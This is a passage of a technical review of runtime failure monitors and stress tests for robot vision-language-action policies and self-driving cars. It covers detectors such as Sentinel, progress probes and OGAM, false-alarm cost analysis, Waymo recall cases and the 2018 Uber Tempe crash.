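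|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Plan consistency | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Box | Vision-language model | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Box | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Chair | Plan consistency | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Chair | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Chair | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The benefit of combining the detectors was clearest in tests where most failures were stalled or misdirected tasks. Plan consistency alone caught 44% of those failures, while Sentinel caught 93% with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. The chair results come from ten failed and ten successful runs, so catching all ten failures is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 26%.

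The box test also showed why unfamiliarity alone is a poor sign of failure. Three detectors that compared the robot's observations with those from successful runs flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, although the policy succeeded in 41% of those runs.

The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 s on average to respond. If it were queried halfway through a 24 s run, its answer would arrive 2 s after the run ended. Agia and colleagues argue that this delay matters less for stalled tasks, which rarely need urgent action. But a car that consistently plans to hold its speed as a pedestrian steps out is neither erratic nor stalled, and it needs an immediate response. Agia and colleagues also state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

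### Progress Probes: estimating how much of the task remains

Plan consistency did much worse on a newer policy. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had an AUROC of 0.48 in simulation on π0.5, an open VLA. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result shows that a signal that works on one policy may fail on another. It doesn't contradict the Sentinel experiments, which used different policies trained separately for each task.

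Bhardwaj and colleagues instead estimated progress from the policy's own activations. They trained a probe, a simple linear formula, on successful demonstrations. The training labels need no human judgement, because a frame a quarter of the way through a successful run always has 75% of the run remaining. During operation, the monitor calculates

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

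where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the probe's estimate of the share remaining at time $t$ and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 20 s, half the task should remain after 10 s. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set on held-out successful demonstrations.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, 300 of which failed. The following results show how many failures the probe and three other monitors had caught at different points, with each monitor's threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. SAFE is a failure detector trained on the policy's activations, and Robometer is a vision-language model that estimates progress from video.

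| Monitor | Trained on failed runs | Caught by halfway | Caught by three-quarters | Caught by the end | Average alarm, as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 |

Even with an AUROC above 0.9, 36% of failures went undetected, and most alarms came in the second half of the run. The probe's main advantages are that it needs no failed runs for training and takes only 0.026 ms, compared with 550 ms for Robometer.

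The score also partly measures how long a run has lasted. In the 20 s example, a run still going after 30 s has an expected remaining share of −50%, so its score would be 0.5 even if the probe estimated that the task was complete. This helps catch a stuck robot but gives little early warning. It may also have raised the AUROC if failed runs tended to last longer than successful ones.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 runs of each of six tasks on a real robot arm and scored individual moments instead of whole runs. They report an average AUROC of 0.78, although the plain average of the six published task scores is 0.72. Five tasks scored between 0.66 and 0.92. The sixth, pouring coffee beans without spilling any, scored 0.26, so the monitor usually rated moments after a failure as safer than normal ones. They suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations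 much. But when they left this task out of the training data, its score rose to 0.84. These figures are unstable because each task had only ten failed runs.

Progress is also a poor guide to safety when harm doesn't delay the task. For example, a car can make good progress while passing a pedestrian at 10 m/s without detecting them.

### Detectors trained on failures

SAFE learns from successful and failed runs, but it labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the training data marks the successful grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by training their detector to meet two conditions. Its highest score in a failed run must exceed its highest score in a successful one, and its scores within a failed run must be higher on average after their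 sharpest rise than before it. A single label for the whole run is then enough for the detector to learn roughly when a failure began.

The alarm threshold is set using conformal prediction on successful calibration runs, with a separate value for each moment in the run. This limits false alarms only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it does not limit missed failures.

That condition can fail on new tasks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tuned a SAFE-style detector to a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating detectors with deliberately altered examples makes them more robust to such shifts.

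Identifying the type of failure is harder still. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), detectors on a real robot identified the right type in 54% to 57% of cases on familiar tasks, but only 13% to 22% on new ones. Random guessing would score 20%. A monitor that can't distinguish a dropped object from a blocked arm is little use for choosing a fallback.

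Other detectors combine signals or predict outcomes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either the planned actions or the activations look abnormal, since unusual activations can appear before the robot moves erratically. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

### Comparing a car's stated manoeuvre with its path

Some driving VLAs write a short explanation before they plan a path, so a monitor can compare the two. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that plans the next 6.4 s of driving. For example, the monitor should raise an alarm if the explanation calls for a stop but the path only slows the car.

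Yu and colleagues collected 150 explanations and paths from simulated drives and first checked whether the explanations were reliable. A third were not, usually because they described something the camera images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Only three of the eight explanations about yielding were reliable. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path.

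The monitor asks a second model, called the judge, to score the match from 1 to 5, and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. Raw coordinates can mislead the judge on a bend. In one scene, the explanation called for moving slightly left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road itself curved right, and relative to its lane the car had moved left as stated. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the judge the car's position relative to the lane, which improved the results with all four judges:

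| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms among matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 81% of mismatches, and 84% of its alarms were correct, which gives a combined F1 score of 0.82. It was much weaker as a warning of danger, because only seven of its 25 alarms concerned an unsafe path. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a car slowing slightly more than its stated plan called for.

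Speed is also a problem. A car at 10 m/s travels 37.5 m before DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returns a verdict. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, was almost fast enough to check the car's ten plans a second but raised the most false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

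An explanation and a path can agree and both be wrong. At the kerb, the model might explain that it is holding its speed because the pedestrian is waiting, and plan a matching path, when the pedestrian has already stepped out and the model has failed to notice. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their explanations, as did five of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not be what led to its decision.

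The accuracy figures cover only explanations that people had already judged reliable, and no one could make those judgments ten times a second in a moving car. The alarms also never controlled the car, so the study could not show whether acting on them would make driving safer.

### When failures are rare

Half the runs in the progress-probe and chair tests were failures, which makes a monitor's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Suppose a robot completes 100,000 runs and fails in ten. A monitor catches nine of the failures and wrongly stops 4% of the good runs:

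$$\text{false alarms} = 0.04 \times 99{,}990 \approx 4{,}000, \qquad \text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{9}{9 + 4{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

In a test with 50 failures and 50 successes, the same monitor would catch 45 failures and raise two false alarms, so 96% of its alarms would be real. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has far more failures.

The monitor could raise only nine false alarms in the 100,000 runs, or one in about 11,000 successful runs, if half its alarms were to be real. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 33,000 successful runs without a false alarm to show that it met this target. Agia and colleagues used 50 successful runs to set the thresholds for their simulated tests.

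Whether 4,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback. If each one pauses the robot for two seconds, the robot loses a little over two hours in total. If each one takes five minutes of a person's time, the total is 333 hours. That may be worthwhile to prevent nine injuries, but probably not to prevent nine dropped spoons.

### Does acting on the alarm help?

An accurate alarm is useful only if the response improves the outcome. The robot may already be unable to recover, or the intervention may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether interventions helped using RESCUE, a method that saves the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every eight or ten steps. They could return to any saved moment, including the one nearest an alarm, and compare what happened with and without an intervention.

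They ran two VLAs on tabletop tasks and generated 128,340 continuations from the saved states. In some, the policy carried on, and in others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, released any object it was holding, pulled back and tried again. They called a moment recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing within the original time limit.

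OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two policies, failed in 66 runs of the main test. Only 14 of these runs had a saved moment from which the policy had a good chance of recovering by carrying on. If the robot could also use the script, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither response offered a good chance at any saved moment. For one deliberately weakened version of the policy, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

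Timing was also a problem. With both responses available, the last point at which a run could be recovered came at a median of step 64 out of 220. In failed runs, a simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped moving did so at step 133 on average. By then, the best remaining option was often to stop and start again.

#### The price of a false alarm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when such a restart is worthwhile. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still breaks even is

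$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d \times \text{cost saved per failure caught}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail and $d$ is the share of failures that the monitor catches. In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, 13.7% of runs failed and the stopped-arm monitor caught 87.9% of them. Stopping at step 133 saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09, while a false alarm cost about 1.24 because the robot had to reset and repeat the task. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. The break-even rate was 1.01%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so using it cost more than never intervening.

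Even if a detector identified every failure at the first step, its false alarms would have to be limited to about 3% of successful runs. This limit also falls as failures become rarer. If only ten runs in 100,000 failed, the limit for the stopped-arm monitor would be about one false alarm in 130,000 successful runs.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, standard measures of accuracy and timing supported using the monitor in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared total costs, none of the 15 was clearly better than never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but the two main tests still did not establish a benefit. A SAFE-style detector reduced costs in some tests of a weakened policy that failed more often.

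Part of the disagreement came from run length. Every failure in the study lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the stopped-arm monitor used only the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

These costs suit a robot whose failures only waste time. The study was entirely in simulation, and its model assigned no cost to broken objects or injured people. If the same formula included a cost for damage, the stopped-arm monitor would break even once it prevented damage worth about 0.6 of a reset per failure caught. An injury would count for far more, so even a monitor with many false alarms could be worth using if it stopped the robot in time.

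## Which failures does each approach catch, and which escape both?

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. To prevent similar collisions, engineers have to find out why the stress test did not reveal the failure before release and why the runtime monitor did not stop the car in time. Each method catches the failure only if several conditions all hold.

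### What each method needs

A stress test catches a failure only if:

- its test space, the range of situations it can generate, includes the one that leads to the failure
- the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failure
- the search reaches that situation
- the test counts the outcome as a failure

A monitor on the robot catches a failure only if:

- the sensors provide evidence of the problem
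- that evidence meets one of the monitor's criteria for an alarm
- enough time remains to act
- a safe action is still available, and the fallback takes it

An offline stress test can't find this collision if its scenarios never include a van parked at the kerb. Adding the van doesn't help if the simulator gives the car everyone's exact position, because the van then doesn't hide the pedestrian from the car. Even in a realistic simulation, the search has to find a case where the pedestrian steps out from behind the van at the wrong moment. On the road, the runtime monitor can't detect the pedestrian until they come into view, and by then the car may be closer than the 13 m it needs to stop.

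A method can miss many failures even if each condition usually holds. If each of the four holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones do, the method catches 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of failures. Extra effort helps only if it addresses a condition that fails. Running more simulations makes the search more likely to reach a dangerous situation, but it can't make up for a van missing from the simulation or for simulated sensors that never miss anyone.

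### Seven kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Stress test | Monitor on the robot | Escapes both if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but known situation | Good chance, if the search concentrates on dangerous cases | Works if the danger becomes clear early enough | The search settles on other failures and the danger appears late |
| Unfamiliar scene | Usually missed, because nobody included it | May flag it, along with many harmless scenes | The scene looks ordinary to the monitor |
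| Sudden movement | Good chance, if the human model allows it | Often too late | The human model rules it out and the car is already close |
| Hidden person | Found only if objects block the simulated sensors' view | No evidence until the person appears, so it must limit speed beforehand | Both treat hidden space as empty |
| Broken rule without a near-collision | Found only if the test checks the rule | Caught only if the monitor has the rule and can tell when it applies | Both check only for collisions |
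| Slow change in human behaviour | Missed, because the human model describes past behaviour | Hard to notice within one encounter | Nobody compares encounters over months |
| Sensing error shared by controller and monitor | Found if the test injects the error | Missed without an independent source of information | The simulator always supplies correct positions |

Stress tests work best on rare situations that engineers have already thought of, such as the cut-ins in the truck study. A monitor that intervened only at the last moment would have been less effective there, because avoiding some of the collisions eventually required harder braking than the truck could manage.

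A search can also make a simulated pedestrian leap into the road as many times as engineers want. The trust-based monitor in the kerb example, by contrast, needed seven observations, too many for a pedestrian who stepped out 15 m ahead. But finding a collision doesn't always show engineers what to fix, as Koren and colleagues found when their simulated pedestrian turned towards the car.

Unfamiliar scenes are harder for a stress test because engineers can't deliberately simulate something they haven't thought of. A simulation can only produce such a scene by combining familiar things in a way they didn't plan. A monitor can flag unfamiliar inputs, but many of them are harmless, like some of the unfamiliar boxes in the Sentinel experiments.

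A slow change in human behaviour is hard to detect because no single encounter looks unusual. If pedestrians learned that automated cars always give way, the share who step out 12 m ahead might rise over a year from 0.08% to 0.4%. A car that passes 100 pedestrians a day would then encounter this every 2.5 days instead of every 12.5, and its monitor would handle each case as a separate event. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, the total would rise from 80 a day to 400, which an analyst could hardly overlook. The stress test would keep using 0.08% until someone updated its human model.

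### When both methods make the same mistake

Using two methods helps most when they miss different things. The share of dangerous situations that escapes both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{test misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{test misses})$$

If the test misses 10% of situations, the monitor misses 20%, and their misses are independent, 2% escape both. If the monitor also fails in every situation the test misses, 10% escape both.

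The model of human behavior is one possible reason that both approaches miss the same failure. Engineers may use the same recordings to train the car's predictor, build the simulated pedestrian and set the monitor's thresholds. If the recordings contain no young children, all three will lack information about how young children move.

Sensing is another source of failure. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), written by the head of a company called STATE16, reviews cases in which a robot acts confidently on a wrong picture of its surroundings. The paper calls these failures silent because the software keeps running normally. In its example, a warehouse robot has an outdated map, or something hides a pallet from its sensors, so an aisle appears clear and the planner proposes a shortcut through it. The instruction passes a check because moving to a pallet is a harmless request, and the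 low-level controller accepts the shortcut because it uses the same map. The fixed map in the humanoid switching experiment created the same risk.

Or's remedy is to approve an action only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. His robot moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 s to react and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a margin of 0.2 m, it needs

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ m}$$

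If the robot can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, the monitor should reject the command even though no obstacle is visible. This works only if the monitor receives some indication that the view is blocked or the map is old. If the cameras miss a person in plain view and report high confidence, the monitor will consider too narrow a range of situations.

A second type of sensor can help, though heavy rain may affect both types. Engineers can also test for the problem before release by deleting a person from the data that the controller and monitor receive, much as Nascimento and colleagues did with vehicles.

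### Waymo's crash record and recalls

Waymo operates driverless taxis in US cities. When it recalls its software over a safety defect, it files a description with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These filings describe failures in real traffic.

Waymo's fleet has a good crash record. In December 2025, the company's figures showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NPR also reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. By September 2026, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,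 2026). These figures count crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not affect them.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Incidents described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Setting off again before a school bus had stopped signalling | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Driving restrictions, with a final remedy still to come |
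| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy still to come |
| November 2026 | Moving off after an officer had signalled the car to stop | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update |

The vehicle numbers count every car that ran the software, whether or not it behaved incorrectly. Waymo wrote the filings, so the causes stated in them are the company's own account.

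Much of that account concerns fleet monitoring, in which company staff review incidents from many cars. Reviewers act after an encounter ends, too late to protect the first person at risk as an on-board monitor could, but they have hindsight and can change the software or close a road to every car at once. The filings contain little about Waymo's on-board monitors or pre-release tests, so they can show what a test or monitor would have needed in order to catch each failure, but not why Waymo's checks missed it.

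### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then moved off too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

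A change to the predictor had therefore caused a system-level failure. The feature that moved the car was older and had not produced this behaviour before. Tests of the predictor alone could not have revealed the failure, because it depended on how the planner used the forecast.

To catch this failure in simulation, engineers would need to include a bus that stays stopped long enough that the car might start to move. They would also have to count an early departure as a failure even with no child nearby, since a test that checks only for collisions would record a pass.

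On the road, a monitor would have had enough time to act, because a car that has already stopped only has to stay where it is. The monitor would need to recognise the bus's lights or stop arm and have a rule that the car must wait until the bus stops signalling. Waymo points out that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working throughout. Those sensors could help protect a child in front of the car, but they did not make the car obey the rule.

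Fleet monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Outside the company, an Atlanta television station aired a video in September, and media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October.

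Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the behaviour. The citations fell between 25 September and 14 November. NPR reports that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, which works out at roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate understates the problem, because cars rarely meet a stopped school bus and not every violation leads to a citation. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas counted 19 violations in its area alone, an average of 1.5 a week.

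#### Did the fix work?

Waymo reported that it had validated the update before installing it. But on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

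In one of the later cases, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a bus loading students in Austin, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Austin ISD had already reported five violations after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November 2025 that updates were in place. However, Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may not have had it yet.

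*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that "most" is weak evidence about how well the fix worked, because NHTSA has not disclosed the total. If the count runs up to the opening of the query, the period after the fix was about six times as long as the eight weeks between the first known case and the fix. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by 80%, most of the violations in those two periods would still have come after the fix. The later violations may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish.

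### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The car had evidence of the danger but responded inadequately. A monitor that only checked whether the car slowed down for deep water would have raised no alarm. To catch the problem, a simulation would need to model how water affects the car's motion and count driving into the water as a failure. A test designed around collisions with other road users could miss the problem, since a flooded road may have no one else on it.

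Waymo restricted driving the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher flood risk. These restrictions protected the whole fleet without waiting for new software, but they do not improve how a car responds to a flood they do not cover.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, five of them on the same day, failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone,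 or both.

The two explanations call for different checks. If the car hasn't recognised the roadworks zone, a monitor using the same sensors can't help, but one with a list of planned roadworks could. If the car has recognised the zone but prioritises another hazard, the monitor already has the evidence and needs a stricter rule about entering the zone.

Cars that share software can make the same mistake in the same area on one day, as seven human drivers would be unlikely to do, because a scene that misleads one car may well mislead the next. These shared failures can also make fleet monitoring especially effective, since a single report is enough for the company to close a road to all its cars.

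The June remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote staff give more help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Citing the filing for recall 26E086, Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury. Nobody can tell from these counts whether the June remedy reduced the incident rate without also knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

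In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A rolling roadblock may have no cones or closure signs, so a rule based on those would not cover it. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US.

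### The officer hidden from view

The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that something temporarily hid the officer from view.

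The evidence that a monitor needed had been available moments earlier. A monitor that judged each moment only by what was then visible could have approved the move. The rule has to apply until the officer gives a new signal, which signal temporal logic can express with its "until" operator:

$$\text{stopped} \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; \text{signal to go}$$

A car that followed this rule literally would wait forever if the officer walked away, so the rule also needs a fallback, such as asking a remote operator.

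This collision would be hard to find by random simulation, because it requires an officer, traffic that blocks the view at the wrong moment and another vehicle behind an obstruction. If each of these appeared independently in one simulated junction in 100, all three would appear together in one junction in a million. A guided search could find the collision more easily if the simulator included officers and their signals.

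Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, six months after the collision. In the flood case, restricting where the cars could drive had taken less than a day. That approach is harder to use here because police may direct traffic by hand at almost any junction.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction Zones*, Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said the impact was significantly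 slower and less severe than it would have been with an attentive human driver.

On Waymo's account, the car detected the child and braked but ran out of room. A monitor that reacts only to visible people could have done little more. A slightly lower speed might have made a difference, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. If the car braked steadily from 17 mph to 6 mph, the highest speed from which it could have stopped completely in the same distance is

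$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} = \sqrt{253} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The braking force cancels out, so the estimate does not depend on it. The estimate does rely on Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes that the child would have run to the same spot. It does not show that 17 mph was too fast given what the car could detect beforehand.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It is also looking at how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, whether they keep to speed limits, and what this car did after the impact.

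A monitor could use such surroundings to limit speed before anyone appears. The car in the kerb example needs $0.3v + v^2/10$ metres to stop. If a child could run out from behind a vehicle 6 m ahead, the car could travel at no more than 6.4 m/s (14 mph) and still stop in time. At 2 m, the limit would be 3.2 m/s (7 mph), so a car that always assumed a hidden child would have to pass every parked vehicle very slowly. Engineers have to decide where to apply such a rule, and a school street at drop-off time is a strong candidate.

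A stress test can include children who are hidden from view, but the result depends on which collisions count as failures. If the test doesn't count any collision that braking could no longer prevent when the child appeared, it won't show that the car was approaching too fast.

### False alarms and the Tempe collision

A collision in March 2018 shows what can happen when engineers put too much weight on avoiding false alarms. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's software detected her 5.6 s before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her, including to a vehicle and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 s before impact.

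Even then, it did not brake immediately. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary emergency manoeuvres, so it had added a one-second delay called action suppression. During that second, the software verified the hazard and calculated another path, while the safety operator had a chance to take over. The car, moving at about 40 mph, travelled 18 m during the delay. It began to slow 0.2 s before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone and did not take control in time. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so no independent system could intervene.

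Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 m from Herzberg when the software recognised the danger. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 23 m, even if the brakes act instantly. Immediate hard braking would still have greatly reduced the impact speed. But the software had already taken 4.4 s after detecting Herzberg to recognise that the car would hit her, and the car covered almost 80 m in that time.

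## How can tests and monitors strengthen each other?

Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. Before release, developers can run the monitor in simulated encounters and count the false alarms and missed failures at each possible threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda in which tests supply the runtime monitor with thresholds and known kinds of failure. Developers can also use logs from a monitored robot to choose encounters for the next tests.

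### Setting a threshold with failures from tests

Suppose a monitor gives every encounter a risk score, and a stress test has produced $n$ failures. If the team sets the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them, the monitor catches all $n$. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

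The team needs about 20 failures to keep this chance at 5%, and about 100 to keep it at 1%. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a similar condition for its own monitor. With fewer examples, the monitor can meet its target only by raising an alarm constantly.

A controller that fails once in 10,000 encounters would need about 200,000 random simulations to produce 20 failures. A guided search finds failures much faster, but the calculation of the monitor's threshold assumes that failures in use will resemble those from the test. The collisions that adaptive stress testing found in the truck study required very unusual sensor errors. If such extreme cases also receive unusually high risk scores, a threshold based on them will be too high for ordinary failures. It is better to base the threshold on failures sampled in proportion to their likelihood, as DiFS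 attempts to do.

Tests can also show whether a problem lies in the alarm or in the fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* simulated a drone with a perfect monitor, so the alarm could not be the cause of any failure. One version of the controller always kept a safe escape route available, even if this meant changing its normal flight path. A version that didn't do this had to crash-land in an unsafe area despite the perfect alarm.

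### OGAM: from reworded instructions to a monitor

A robot that follows written instructions needs tests of its language understanding as well as its movements, because users can phrase the same request in many ways. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, tested four vision-language-action models on ten simulated kitchen tasks. All four completed every task when given its standard instruction. The researchers then reworded each instruction in 13 ways without changing the task or the scene. Across these 130 instructions, success fell to 48% for OpenVLA, 81% for UniVLA, 88% for OpenVLA-OFT and 92% for π0.5.

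A second test combined familiar actions and objects in new ways. The combinations gave 234 possible instructions, so Darwish and colleagues chose a smaller set that still included every pairing of an action with an object. None of the policies followed any of the 87 new instructions, although a robot could have carried out 24 of them. OpenVLA often performed a task from its training instead. In 13 of its runs, it also created a hazard that nobody had asked for, such as turning on a stove and leaving it unattended.

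Successful and failed runs often differed in which objects influenced the robot's actions. Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring, or OGAM, uses this difference to detect failures:

1. Each time the policy chooses its next actions, calculate how strongly each part of the camera image influenced the choice. This is the policy's attention.
2. Add up the attention on the objects named in the instruction, on the strongest competing object, on all other objects and on the robot's gripper.
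3. Compare the sequence so far with a successful run, allowing each phase of the task to take more or less time.
4. Calculate one score that rises when attention departs from the successful sequence, and another that stays high if the full sequence never appears.
5. After the first 2 s, stop the robot if either score stays above its threshold for 3 s.

For "put the bowl on the plate", the first score would rise if the robot attended to the stove instead. The second would stay high if the robot stalled before picking up the bowl.

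The thresholds come from successful runs only. For each one, Darwish and colleagues calculated the lowest threshold that would have let it finish, then chose a value that should stop about 5% of successful runs. With OpenVLA's 63 successes, this was the 61st lowest value. These are the results for the reworded instructions:

| Policy | Failures detected | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop |
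|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
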